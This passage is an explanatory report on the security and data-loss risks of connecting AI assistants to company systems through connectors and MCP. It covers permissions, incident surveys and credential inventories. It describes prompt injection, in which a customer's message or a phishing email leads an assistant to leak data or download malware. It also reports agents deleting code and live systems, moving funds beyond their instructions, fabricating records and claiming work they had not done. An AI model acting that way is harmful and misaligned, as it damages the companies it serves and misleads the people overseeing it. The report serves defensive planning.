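# Connecting AI tools to internal company systems: security exposures and accidental data destruction

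## What it means to connect an AI tool to internal systems

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer requests. Without a connection to company systems, it can use only what the model learned in training and what the user types or uploads. Connecting it gives it access to the company's mail, files, databases or cloud accounts, so that it can find information there and, often, change it. Some assistants answer one question at a time. Others, usually called agents, carry out a task in many steps and choose their own actions.

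Many large companies now do this. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40 percent said their company was scaling up its use of agents, compared with 22 percent at smaller companies. Both figures are probably too high for business as a whole. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that only 17 to 20 percent of US businesses used AI of any kind between December 2025 and May 2026.

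*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, cites agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Stein attributes these incidents to the agents having tools for irreversible actions, which let them send email, execute code and modify databases.

### How a model comes to act

The example from here on is an invented book distributor with 200 staff, which buys from publishers and sells to bookshops. Its support desk uses an assistant with four connections.

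| System | What the assistant can do | What the desk uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff mail | Read | Finding what a bookshop or courier wrote |
| Shared files | Read | Price lists, publishers' contracts, the returns policy |
| Support tickets | Read and update, including replies that go to the customer | Answering routine questions |
| Orders database | Run queries | Checking what shipped, when, and at what discount |

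A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or a database itself. Instead, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run something such as a search, a database statement or a shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). A second program, the harness, applies any restrictions and carries out the operation.

Suppose a bookshop opens a ticket because 40 copies of a cookbook have not arrived, and a support worker asks the assistant to find out why and reply. The assistant then handles the request in a loop.

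1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will work from. It contains the worker's request, the company's standing instructions and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the values it needs.
2. The model produces a tool call, for example `{"name": "find_order", "arguments": {"order_number": "48213"}}`. At this point nothing has happened in the orders database.
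3. The harness checks the call against its restrictions, if it has any, and passes it on. The query runs.
4. The result comes back as text: two parcels left the warehouse on Tuesday and one came back. The harness adds this to the model's context, which is everything the model has in front of it when it produces its next output.
5. The model works through the enlarged context and produces another tool call, this time a search of staff mail for the courier's message. After that comes a call that posts a reply on the ticket. When the model produces an ordinary answer to the worker instead of a tool call, the loop ends.

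*AgentBound* (2025), a paper on confining agents, describes the same cycle in general terms: the model generates structured instructions, software interprets them and runs the tool, and the results go back into the model's context.

The worker wrote one sentence, and the assistant made three tool calls that the worker hadn't specified. That is most of the appeal, but it also determines where a company can set reliable limits. A line in the prompt such as "never delete a ticket" is more text for the model to work from, and the model may or may not comply. If the harness or the ticket system refuses to delete tickets, the limit holds whatever the model produces.

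### Connectors, tokens and the Model Context Protocol

The harness reaches each system through a connector, which is software that links an assistant to one system, such as a mailbox or a database, and turns a tool call into an operation that the system can run. The connector also needs permission, usually in the form of a token, a digital credential that lets software act on an account without a password. When the distributor's orders database receives a query with a valid token, it runs the query. It cannot distinguish a query that came from an employee's request from one caused by a stranger's email or a mistake by the model.

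An assistant's authority is everything its credentials allow it to read, change or delete, whether or not a task needs it. The support desk asks the assistant only about bookshops' orders, but if the assistant's token also gives access to the payroll tables, its authority includes payroll.

Tools and credentials can together give an AI tool access to an internal system, even if nobody set them up as a connection. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that executes code and has a suitable token. A company that counts only the connectors on its settings page will miss the last two.

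Most connectors now follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that before MCP, linking M assistants to N systems could take M × N separate pieces of software. Ten assistants and twenty systems would need up to 200. With MCP, each assistant and each system needs to support the standard only once, which makes 30 implementations. MCP's documentation compares it to a USB-C port.

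MCP calls connectors "servers" and the assistant product the "host". Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes how the host runs one or more "clients" that communicate with the servers. The client requests a server's list of tools, the model selects one, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result. Each request includes credentials, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to use them to limit the list to tools that the caller's permissions cover.

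The server returns errors the same way. If a call fails because a date is in the wrong format, the server describes the problem in its result, and the client should pass that to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This helps with formatting mistakes, but it also means that the model may continue the task after a failed call, possibly using a different tool.

MCP standardises how AI tools connect to other systems but leaves supervision largely to whoever builds the product. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, so a buyer cannot assume that an assistant that supports MCP will ask before it acts. In the project's announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said that the new design lets Supabase's tools check with the user before running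 a query that would delete data, which had been hard to do before.

According to the same announcement, the main MCP software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though this figure doesn't show how many companies use MCP. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners at eight internet and finance companies for *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*. All 20 considered MCP critical to their work, though the researchers had picked them because they already used it.

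### Reading, writing and running commands

Connections come in three grades.

**Reading.** The assistant can search and retrieve but changes nothing. The distributor's mail and file connections are of this grade.

With **write access**, the assistant can create or change records through predefined operations, such as updating a ticket or sending a message. The model fills in the values for each operation.

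An assistant connected to a shell or a cloud account can run code and shell commands, or create and delete servers and databases. Because the model writes the commands itself, nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Only its credentials and the restrictions around it limit its actions.

Stein sorts tools in a similar way, separating those that perceive from those that act, and narrow tools from general-purpose ones, and finds that general-purpose action tools extend an agent's reach the most. Action tools grew from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, and tools that let an agent operate a whole browser or computer drove the increase. The study covers only public MCP tools and uses downloads to estimate use. It attributes 90 percent of those downloads to software development, so its findings apply more to programmers' agents than to those on a support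 desk.

A connection may allow more than its description suggests. The distributor's staff think of the assistant as looking things up in the orders database, but its connector may also be able to delete data. One of the sample tools in the MCP specification, `execute_sql`, accepts any query as free text, and SQL, the standard language for databases, has commands for deleting rows and whole tables as well as retrieving them. If the distributor's connector works like that sample, whether the connection is really read-only depends on what the token permits.

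The grade also affects which harms are possible. *Disclosure* means that data reaches someone who should not have it. Read access is enough to gather the data, but disclosure also requires a way to send it out, such as the distributor's ticket replies. *Deletion* means that data is gone, and *corruption* means that it is still there but wrong. Both require the power to change something. If the orders table is deleted, the warehouse stops within the hour, and a good backup can restore the table. But if the assistant marks 60 unpaid invoices as settled, no error appears, and each night's backup copies the mistake. This is silent corruption, a wrong change that people notice late or never. A backup can't undo disclosure, because a competitor who has seen a price list still knows the prices.

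### Two routes to the same harm

In an attack known as prompt injection, a bookshop owner could write to a distributor's support desk and include a line telling the AI assistant to look up the discounts of the other bookshops in town and add them to its reply. If the model follows that line as an instruction, the assistant queries the orders database and posts the discounts on the ticket, and the ticket system mails them to the owner.

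Data can also leak without an attacker. For example, a support worker asks the assistant to tell Harbour Books what discount it received on its last order. The database holds two customers with that name, and the assistant picks the wrong one, so the reply sent to the customer contains the other shop's discount.

In both cases the assistant used the same two tokens to make a query and then post a reply, so a single decision about permissions affects both. If the distributor restricts order lookups to the customer who opened the ticket, the planted instruction retrieves nothing and the mix-up cannot occur. By contrast, a filter for hostile text would not stop the assistant from confusing two shops called Harbour Books, and a model that makes fewer mix-ups may still follow a stranger's instruction. More generally, Stein says that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave,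 while the tools available to it determine whether harm follows.

Permissions cannot prevent every problem. The assistant has to write on tickets to be useful, so it can still send the right customer a wrong answer, either by mistake or because an attacker manipulated it.

The outsider's route depends on the attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can influence a system or take data from it. Anyone in the world can email the distributor, and a hostile email that once reached only an employee, who might fall for it, now also reaches software that can query the orders database. Publishers who send catalogues for the shared folder and customers who open tickets have the same kind of access. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, available on the Australian Cyber Security Centre's site,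 includes an example in which attackers plant malicious prompts in phishing emails to get a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Connectors also add to the attack surface because, according to the guidance as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, "every individual component in an agentic AI system widens the attack surface".

For mistakes the assistant makes unaided, the system it is working in matters more. Production is the live system customers depend on, and staging is the copy a company uses for testing. A bad command against the distributor's staging database takes someone an afternoon to fix, but the same command in production stops deliveries. Keeping the two systems separate protects production only if their credentials are separate too, because a token that opens both leaves production exposed to a mistake made during a test. And if the staging copy contains real customers' names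 and addresses, a leak from it is as serious as one from production.

### How this differs from an ordinary integration

Companies linked their systems long before language models existed. Every night, the distributor runs a program that copies the delivery status of each open order into the matching ticket. The program reads one column and fills in one field. If a customer types a malicious instruction into an order note, the program has no step that would act on it. Such programs have bugs and security holes, but a reviewer can list their operations before they go live, and a test that passes once should pass again on the same input.

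*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) identifies two properties that distinguish an AI assistant from ordinary software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) delivers data and instructions through one channel into one context, where the model cannot reliably tell them apart. The model can also respond differently to identical inputs, so ordinary software tests cannot prove that a safeguard works if it relies on the model behaving predictably. Such tests can prove that a check rejects expired tokens, but not that a filter removes hostile instructions from text, because new wording can get round the filter.

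ChatGPT's plugins, an early kind of connector that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, offered a middle ground. Each plugin could perform only the operations it declared in advance, and each went through a review before publication. Li and colleagues consider them the high point of this kind of constraint, and attribute their low adoption partly to these restrictions. A company can get much of the same benefit by choosing narrow tools. A `find_order` tool that accepts only an order number cannot delete a table, whatever text the model produces, because the programmer has again fixed what each operation does. The model's output still determines which operations run, in what order and with which values, and a tool that looks up customers by name will accept either Harbour Books.

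## What incidents organisations have reported, and how far the counts can be trusted

AI agents have disclosed, deleted and corrupted data at real organisations, sometimes because of an attacker and sometimes because the agent made a mistake. The reports are good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does. In surveys published in 2026, the share of organisations with an agent-related incident or breach ranges from about 20 percent to 98 percent.

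### Sorting incidents by cause and effect

The examples in the table below come from three collections. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gathers failures that users of AI coding tools reported publicly. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data-security company Cyera, sorts press reports and incident databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events, including attacks and security researchers' demonstrations.

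| Effect | Example | Attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send data out, without the user clicking on anything in it | Yes, in a demonstration | Kumar and colleagues |
| Deletion | A coding agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code in an eight-hour session | None | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Silent corruption | An agent made up records, which then passed as real data | None | Halamish and Tokarev |
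| Service disruption | An internal agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and recreated part of a live system while troubleshooting, which caused an outage of about 13 hours | None | Halamish and Tokarev |
| Unauthorised action | Told to close one cryptocurrency position, an agent moved nearly all of the user's available balance, about $1,446, into another trading account | None | Halamish and Tokarev |
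| Financial loss | An agent set up a $375-a-month database for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill | None | Al Hasan and Biswas |

One event can belong in several rows. The Amazon outage began as a deletion, and the oversized database was first an unauthorised purchase and then a loss. Attackers appear only once because Al Hasan and Biswas looked only for failures in ordinary use, and Halamish and Tokarev wrote mainly about cases without an attacker.

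In the catalogue by Kumar and colleagues, attacks and ways to attack outnumber failures with no attacker by more than four to one, but the two are nearly level, at 97 and 87, among records of real harm. Most of the difference comes from 199 weaknesses that someone found and disclosed and 86 demonstrations by researchers. Only 5 of those 285 records had a consequence for a real person or company, including a research test that ran code on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to it. Of the 110 attacks or attempted attacks seen in the wild, 92 did real harm, as did 87 of the 92 failures with no attacker.

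The catalogue also includes 44 records about self-driving vehicles and other robots, which have little to do with company data. Kumar and colleagues give separate figures for generative AI systems that took the harmful action themselves. Of those records with real harm, 47 came from attacks, disclosures or demonstrations, and 34 had no attacker. Halamish and Tokarev found no attacker in 188 of their 344 cases, or 55 percent. Both teams drew on public incident databases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources. A company that prepares only for hostile text, or only for mistakes, overlooks roughly half of the recorded harm.

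### Surveys of companies

The most detailed survey figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026). The Alliance, a not-for-profit security body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and 65 percent reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. Of those, 61 percent reported data exposure, 43 percent operational disruption and 35 percent financial losses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* also cites the full report's figures for unintended actions in business processes (41 percent) and delays to services (31 percent).

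The 61 percent applies only to respondents who had an incident, so about 40 percent of all respondents (0.65 × 0.61) had data exposure. The same calculation gives 28 percent for disruption, 27 percent for unintended actions and 23 percent for financial losses.

It is hard to know what the forty percent of companies experienced, because the press release sets no threshold for data exposure. A password that an agent wrote to an internal log could count the same as a customer list on the open web. According to the release, no respondent reported "zero material business impact", which is odd because near misses are common in any security team's records. Either the respondents didn't regard harmless events as incidents, or a list of possible impacts led them to tick at least one. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' access, paid for the survey and helped to write the questionnaire.

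Two other companies have publicised much higher figures. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, reported 88 percent. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) put the share at 98 percent. Rubrik, which sells a product for undoing agents' mistakes, supported that study.

Other surveys found lower figures. Five days before the Token Security release, the Cloud Security Alliance had published another survey, for Zenity, another agent-security company, that put the figure at 47 percent (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). The identity-security company RSA found 40.7 percent, according to Hinton's *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* (2026). In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), one organisation in five reported an agent-related breach.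 A year earlier, IBM (2025) found that 13 percent of organisations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, a still narrower category.

*AI Agents Are Getting Phished* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a survey for the email-security company IRONSCALES. In it, 77 percent of respondents said an agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content, but only 57 percent had a confirmed case.

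| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | 804 executives at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, all running agents | A "disruptive agent-related incident", no period given | 98% |
| Gravitee | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | A security or data privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", in twelve months | 88% |
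| IRONSCALES, in Hinton | 501 US IT and security leaders at companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees | An agent acting on bad content in twelve months | 77% (57% confirmed) |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, organisations of all sizes | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, organisations of all sizes | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
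| RSA, in Hinton | 2,551 security and technology leaders at organisations with at least 2,500 employees | An agent having led to a security incident, ever | 40.7% |

Differences in wording explain part of the spread. Gravitee's 88 percent includes suspected incidents. So does IRONSCALES's 77 percent, and about a quarter of the companies counted in it had no confirmed case. If the same fraction applied to Gravitee's figure, roughly 65 percent would have had a confirmed incident. Nobody knows whether it does, but Gravitee and the Alliance may have found similar results.

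The Economist Enterprise figure is also likely to be high because every respondent worked at a large company already running agents, and because "disruptive" can cover anything from a lost database to a few hours of confusion. Since 98 percent of respondents gave the same answer, the result doesn't distinguish companies with serious trouble from those with trivial trouble, so it does little to help a company choose between two possible connections.

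The share of organisations reporting an incident also varies with the number of agents they run. In RSA's survey, 19 percent of organisations with fewer than 100 agents reported an incident, compared with 65 percent of those with more than 10,000. A survey that recruits heavy users will therefore find a higher incident rate even if each agent is no more dangerous.

These differences don't explain everything. RSA surveyed large organisations and set no time limit, which should both raise its figure, yet its figure was lower than in either Alliance survey. RSA's chief executive, Greg Nelson, told Hinton that the company had defined neither "AI agent" nor "security incident", and that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot. The two Alliance surveys are just as hard to reconcile. They had similar respondents and the same twelve-month window, and the Alliance ran them only a few months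 apart. Their figures differ by 18 points, but with random samples of that size, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about seven. The most likely explanation is that "agent-related incident" is a looser phrase than "security incident", though agents also became more common between the two surveys.

Press releases and news coverage can overstate the figures further. In the Zenity survey, 53 percent of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions, and 8 percent said that this never happened. The rest presumably didn't know or chose some other answer. In the press release that gave these figures, Zenity's chief executive described such violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". *Infosecurity Magazine* reported the Alliance's "agent-related incidents" as "cybersecurity incidents".

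Each of these sponsors sells a product that addresses a problem its study reports. Rubrik sells recovery, and its study concludes that companies should assume failure and prepare to recover. Token Security sells control over agents' identities, and its survey highlights agents that companies have forgotten to retire. These interests do not make the answers false, but sponsors helped write the questions in both Alliance surveys, and a vendor has little reason to publicise a survey in which few customers had a problem. The figures are best read as showing that many large organisations have had some trouble with agents, and that much of it involved data.

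### Collections of individual cases

Case collections avoid some of these problems because other people can check the event each entry describes. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 issues, which are user reports on the code-hosting site GitHub, from the public pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. They used votes from three language models to select 789 issues that appeared to describe safety failures. Human reviewers then read those and confirmed 547.

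All 547 incidents arose in ordinary work, with no malicious prompt. The researchers rated 326 of them, nearly 60 percent, as high or critical in severity. The most common effect, in three-quarters of cases, was a system working worse or not at all. The researchers also found data loss in 170 cases (31.1 percent), a breach in 101 (18.5 percent) and financial loss in 48 (about 9 percent). In 40.4 percent of cases the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 15.7 percent it had reported doing something it had not done.

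The severity ratings reflect what a programmer would consider serious. "Critical" means immediate and irreversible harm, and the two examples that define it are the loss of 3,000 lines of working code and the $2,400 cloud bill. A bill that size would be a nuisance for the book distributor but would not endanger it. A reader who takes "critical" to mean a threat to the business will overestimate the harm represented by the 60 percent figure.

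More than 65 percent of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems. This may be because those tasks let an agent change things, but it could also just reflect what programmers most often use agents for. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they cannot estimate how often each task fails, so their data cannot support their conclusion elsewhere in the paper that freedom to alter code "significantly increases the likelihood" of a breakdown.

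The severity breakdown for each kind of task is more reliable, since it doesn't require knowing how many tasks went well. High or critical failures made up 65.1 percent of the failures in bug fixing and 68.4 percent in setup and configuration. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were medium or lower. People are more likely to report serious failures than small ones, but that should affect every kind of task.

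Halamish and Tokarev covered a wider range of systems. They screened 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, kept 344 that were relevant to businesses, and found 188 in which an AI system caused damage without an attacker being involved. A language model cleaned and grouped the records, and people then reviewed them.

The subtotals need care. The article divides the cases into three categories of 59, 22 and 137, which add up to 218, or 30 more than the 188. Some cases presumably belong to more than one category, though the article doesn't explain it. The largest category, real-world damage, has two different breakdowns:

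| Type of damage | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 69 | 65 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 29 | 23 |
| Financial harm | 10 | 19 |
| Sum | 138 | 137 |

Deletion makes up about half of the damage in both versions, so that finding holds. The number of cases with financial harm nearly doubles between them, so that count is unreliable. Some cases also fit the definition only loosely. The disruption category includes robotaxis that stranded their passengers. One of the exposures involved 3.7 million customer records from the US retailer Sears, in a database that anyone could reach over the internet. By the article's description, this was a fault in storage or access controls, so an ordinary chatbot with no agent could have exposed the same records.

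The total depends on the screening rules. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public databases and kept the 695 (19 percent) in which an agent failed in its dealings with people. Halamish and Tokarev, who wanted only cases relevant to businesses, kept just under 5 percent of their records.

The counts depend even more on where researchers look. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 in press reports and databases. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 failures on GitHub alone, most of them from 2025. Press reports and databases evidently miss much of what users complain about. GitHub misses problems that companies fix quietly, and it covers coding agents much better than support-desk assistants.

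### Why the counts do not give a rate

The surveys and collections include an incomplete count of incidents and no count of the total tasks or connections. They therefore can't be used to calculate the chance of an incident per task, or per connection per year, which anyone deciding whether to connect an assistant would like to know.

A survey that asks companies whether they had an incident does not measure how often their AI tools fail. Suppose a book distributor's AI assistant handles 50,000 tickets in a year and sends one reply to the wrong bookshop, while a law firm runs an agent ten times in the same year and loses a folder in one of those runs. Both companies would report an incident, although the law firm's failure rate is 5,000 times higher.

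RSA's figures can't be converted into an incident rate per agent either. If 19 percent of companies with 100 agents have had at least one incident, and each agent carries the same independent risk, that risk is about 0.2 percent. A company with 10,000 agents would then expect about 21 incidents, and practically every such company would report at least one. Only 65 percent of the companies with more than 10,000 agents did. Each agent may be safer at a company that runs thousands of them, or such companies may overlook many incidents, but the survey can't show which.

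The counts are also skewed towards incidents that people notice and choose to report. A deleted production database makes the news, but silent corruption may never be discovered, and Halamish and Tokarev expect their collection to undercount harm that leaves no trace. Companies also cannot report incidents caused by agents they don't know about, and 82 percent of respondents in the Token Security survey had discovered such agents in the past year. In RSA's survey, 49 percent of the leaders who were extremely confident of finding every agent reported an incident, compared with 17 percent of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies may have invested after an incident, or that their confidence is misplaced. Companies that monitor their agents closely may also see more of what goes wrong.

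Some entries in incident trackers are not incidents. The OECD's *Heightened Security Risks in AI Agent Adoption*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, collects press coverage of the risks of AI agents. Much of that coverage is about a 2025 survey by the security company SailPoint, in which 80 percent of firms reported unintended actions by agents. An automated system labelled the entry an "AI incident". It also classed some of the individual articles as incidents, some as hazards and some as background information, although several covered the same survey. Anyone who adds up tracker entries without reading them will therefore count coverage of a company's survey as an incident.

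Yearly counts of AI incidents are rising, but growth in AI use could account for the whole increase, so the counts don't show that agents are becoming more dangerous. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology counted 179 AI incidents of all kinds in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, about two and a half times as many as in 2023. Over a slightly longer period, from late 2023 to June 2026, the share of UK businesses using AI almost tripled, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics. The comparison is rough because the incident counts are international and the data on AI use is British.

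Halamish and Tokarev found a jump in cases from December 2025 and attribute it to companies giving coding agents more freedom. That may be right, and Stein's finding that agents increasingly use tools that change things is consistent with it. But Halamish and Tokarev give no figures for how many agents were running, and an increase in that number alone would produce the same jump.

The lack of a comparison group also weakens claims about causes. Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports IBM's latest findings from 602 companies. Among those with an AI-related incident, 92 percent had inadequate access controls. Without the figure for companies that had no incident, we can't tell how much difference better controls would have made. If 90 percent of those companies also had inadequate controls, the two groups would barely differ. For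 anyone connecting an AI tool to internal systems, it is more useful to know that in about one in five affected companies the attacker got in through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service.

A company can calculate an error rate for its own assistant if the software running the assistant records every tool call. It can divide the number of wrong replies or updates it finds by the total number the assistant made. The company would learn more about its own support desk by checking a few hundred randomly chosen tickets by hand than from any of the surveys.

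### Government and insurance figures

The nearest official figures cover breaches of every kind. They come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, for which the UK's DSIT and Home Office surveyed businesses and charities between August and December 2025. Computer Weekly reports that 43 percent of businesses, and 69 percent of large ones, had suffered a breach or attack in the previous year. Phishing was the most common type, affecting 38 percent of businesses, according to the summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*.

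The vendors' surveys report incidents involving agents at a larger share of large companies than these figures show for all cyberattacks and breaches together. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because the samples differ in country and company size, and an agent's mistake is not always a breach. But the comparison does suggest that many of the incidents behind the 88 and 98 percent are minor, or would not count as security breaches in an official survey.

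Insurers have a stronger reason to count carefully because they pay for losses. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in insurance claims data. Allianz describes confirmed AI losses as relatively low, but Michael Daum, who leads its AI claims centre, considers them "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg" because most insurers cannot yet track claims by whether AI played a part.

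This is plausible because of how policies divide up losses. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL with four AI loss scenarios: a payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. Each involves different policies. If the distributor's assistant leaked its customers' discounts, the insurer would probably record a claim as a cyber loss and might not record that an assistant was involved.

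Mislabelling may be only part of the explanation. The Token Security survey implies that 23 percent of organisations lost money through agents in a single year. If many of those losses had been large, insurers would probably have noticed a rise in claims, even mislabelled ones. Allianz is following some AI claims worth millions of euros, so large losses do occur, but most of the losses that companies report in surveys are probably too small to claim for.

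## Establishing whose authority the assistant acts with

An assistant can do whatever its credentials allow, so a company that wants to limit what it does has to know which credentials it holds and whose permissions they carry. When an employee asks for something, the assistant should normally act with that employee's permissions, narrowed to the task. Scheduled work needs a separate account with few permissions. The worst choice for both kinds of work is an account that several programs share, with permissions broad enough for all of them.

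### Listing what is already connected

The first job is an inventory. For each connection, someone should work through these steps in order:

1. Name the assistant and the system it reaches, including indirect routes such as a browser tool that uses an employee's login.
2. Find the credential, and check whether any other software uses it too.
3. Look up what the credential permits in the system that accepts it, because the connector's description may be wrong.
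4. Name one person who answers for the connection.
5. Set the date or event that ends access, and decide who will revoke the credential.

The book distributor's first inventory might look like this.

| System | Credential | What it permits | Owner | Access ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff mail | A token for each support clerk's account | Reading that clerk's mail | Head of support | When the clerk leaves the desk |
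| Shared files | An account that the backup program also uses | Reading every file in the company | IT manager | No date |
| Support tickets | The assistant's own account | Reading and updating tickets | Head of support | 30 June, unless renewed |
| Orders database | A password that a former developer set up | Reading and changing every table, payroll included | Nobody | No date |

The orders database needs attention first. The desk only looks up shipments, but the password would let the assistant change salaries, and no one is responsible for noticing. The list should also include tokens that a connector's supplier holds for the company.

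Any such list will have gaps. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, 82 percent of organisations had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, and 41 percent had done so more than once. Yet 68 percent said they were highly confident in their view of their agents, so at least half of the respondents (68 + 82 − 100) were confident despite having found an unknown agent that year. Only 21 percent had a formal process for retiring agents, and an agent that nobody retires can still have working credentials long after its project ends.

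These figures come from a sponsored survey, and they don't separate a script that summarises meeting notes from an agent that can change invoices. The survey is more useful as a guide to where to look for unknown agents. These agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51 percent) and on AI platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47 percent), followed by business software with built-in automation and developers' own workflows (40 percent each). A company can search those places, then check which outside applications its employees have authorised through its sign-in system.

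Personal accounts are harder to find. In Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), 47 percent of workplace AI conversations were under personal identities. The share was above 60 percent for ChatGPT and below 2 percent for Gemini Enterprise, which Google sells to companies. Some employees also used a work email address with a personal subscription. The report's text says these were 14.4 percent of all workplace conversations, but its chart shows 14.4 percent of conversations under corporate identities, which would be about 8 percent of the total. The share of conversations outside a company subscription was therefore roughly 62 percent if the text is right, or 55 percent if the chart is.

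This data also comes from a vendor, LayerX, a security company that Akamai bought, and covers only organisations on LayerX's platform. It counts conversations, not connections to company systems. An employee who asks a personal ChatGPT account to polish a letter hasn't connected that account to any company system. But if the employee links the account to the company's shared files, the link won't appear in the settings of the company's own AI subscription.

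In May, six government agencies released joint guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends that a company regularly compare its register with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not listed. Refusal makes the register much more useful because an unlisted agent stops working, which gives whoever depends on it a reason to come forward. The company should expect some disruption on the day it starts refusing access.

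### Three ways to give an assistant authority

The distributor's inventory contains all three common arrangements. The assistant accesses mail with the clerk's permissions, tickets through its own account, and files through a shared account.

| Arrangement | What the assistant can reach | What the logs show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requesting user's permissions | Whatever that user can reach | The user, plus the assistant if the system records both | It finds files that the user could always open but never knew about |
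| Its own account | The same things for every user | The assistant, but not who asked, unless the harness records that | A user with few rights gets it to do something that user could not do |
| A shared account with broad rights | Everything that any program on the account needs | Only the account | One mistake or attack can reach everything, and revoking access breaks the other programs |

Aembit's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of surveyed organisations gave agents workload identities (accounts meant for software), 43 percent used shared accounts, and 31 percent let agents operate under a person's identity. These figures total more than 100 percent, so some organisations used more than one approach. Of those surveyed, 68 percent could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

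Nearly three-quarters of respondents to one survey agreed that AI agents often receive more access than they need, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. They were giving their opinion of agents in general, and nobody measured the agents' permissions. Only 228 people responded, and Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to another Alliance publication, *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*.

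An assistant can act with a user's permissions in two ways. In the sound approach, the user signs in and approves the assistant, and the system issues a token that identifies both of them. The log can then record that the assistant opened a file for a particular clerk. In the other approach, the clerk gives the assistant a password, or a developer runs an agent under their own account on a laptop, and the log shows only the person. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute, warns against both sharing passwords and running agents under a user's own account, because the agent can impersonate the user and nobody can establish afterwards who did what.

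The choice of arrangement also changes how much data is within reach. The numbers below are invented, for a distributor with 80,000 shared files.

| Files | One clerk's permissions | The assistant's own account | Shared account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists, publishers' contracts, returns policy | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| The support team's other files | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Other departments' files, open to all staff by mistake | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
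| Closed finance, personnel and sales files | 0 | 0 | 68,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Through the shared account, a clerk who can open 12,000 files can get answers drawn from 80,000. A bookshop owner can too, if the assistant follows an instruction in the owner's email and puts the result in a reply. The assistant's own account reaches the fewest files, 4,000, but it makes them all available to everyone who uses the assistant, including a temporary worker who shouldn't be reading publishers' contracts.

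The distributor can combine the two narrower limits. If the assistant acts with the permissions of the clerk who is asking, and the connector covers only the folders in the first row, the assistant can reach at most 4,000 files, and only those the clerk can already open.

### The confused deputy

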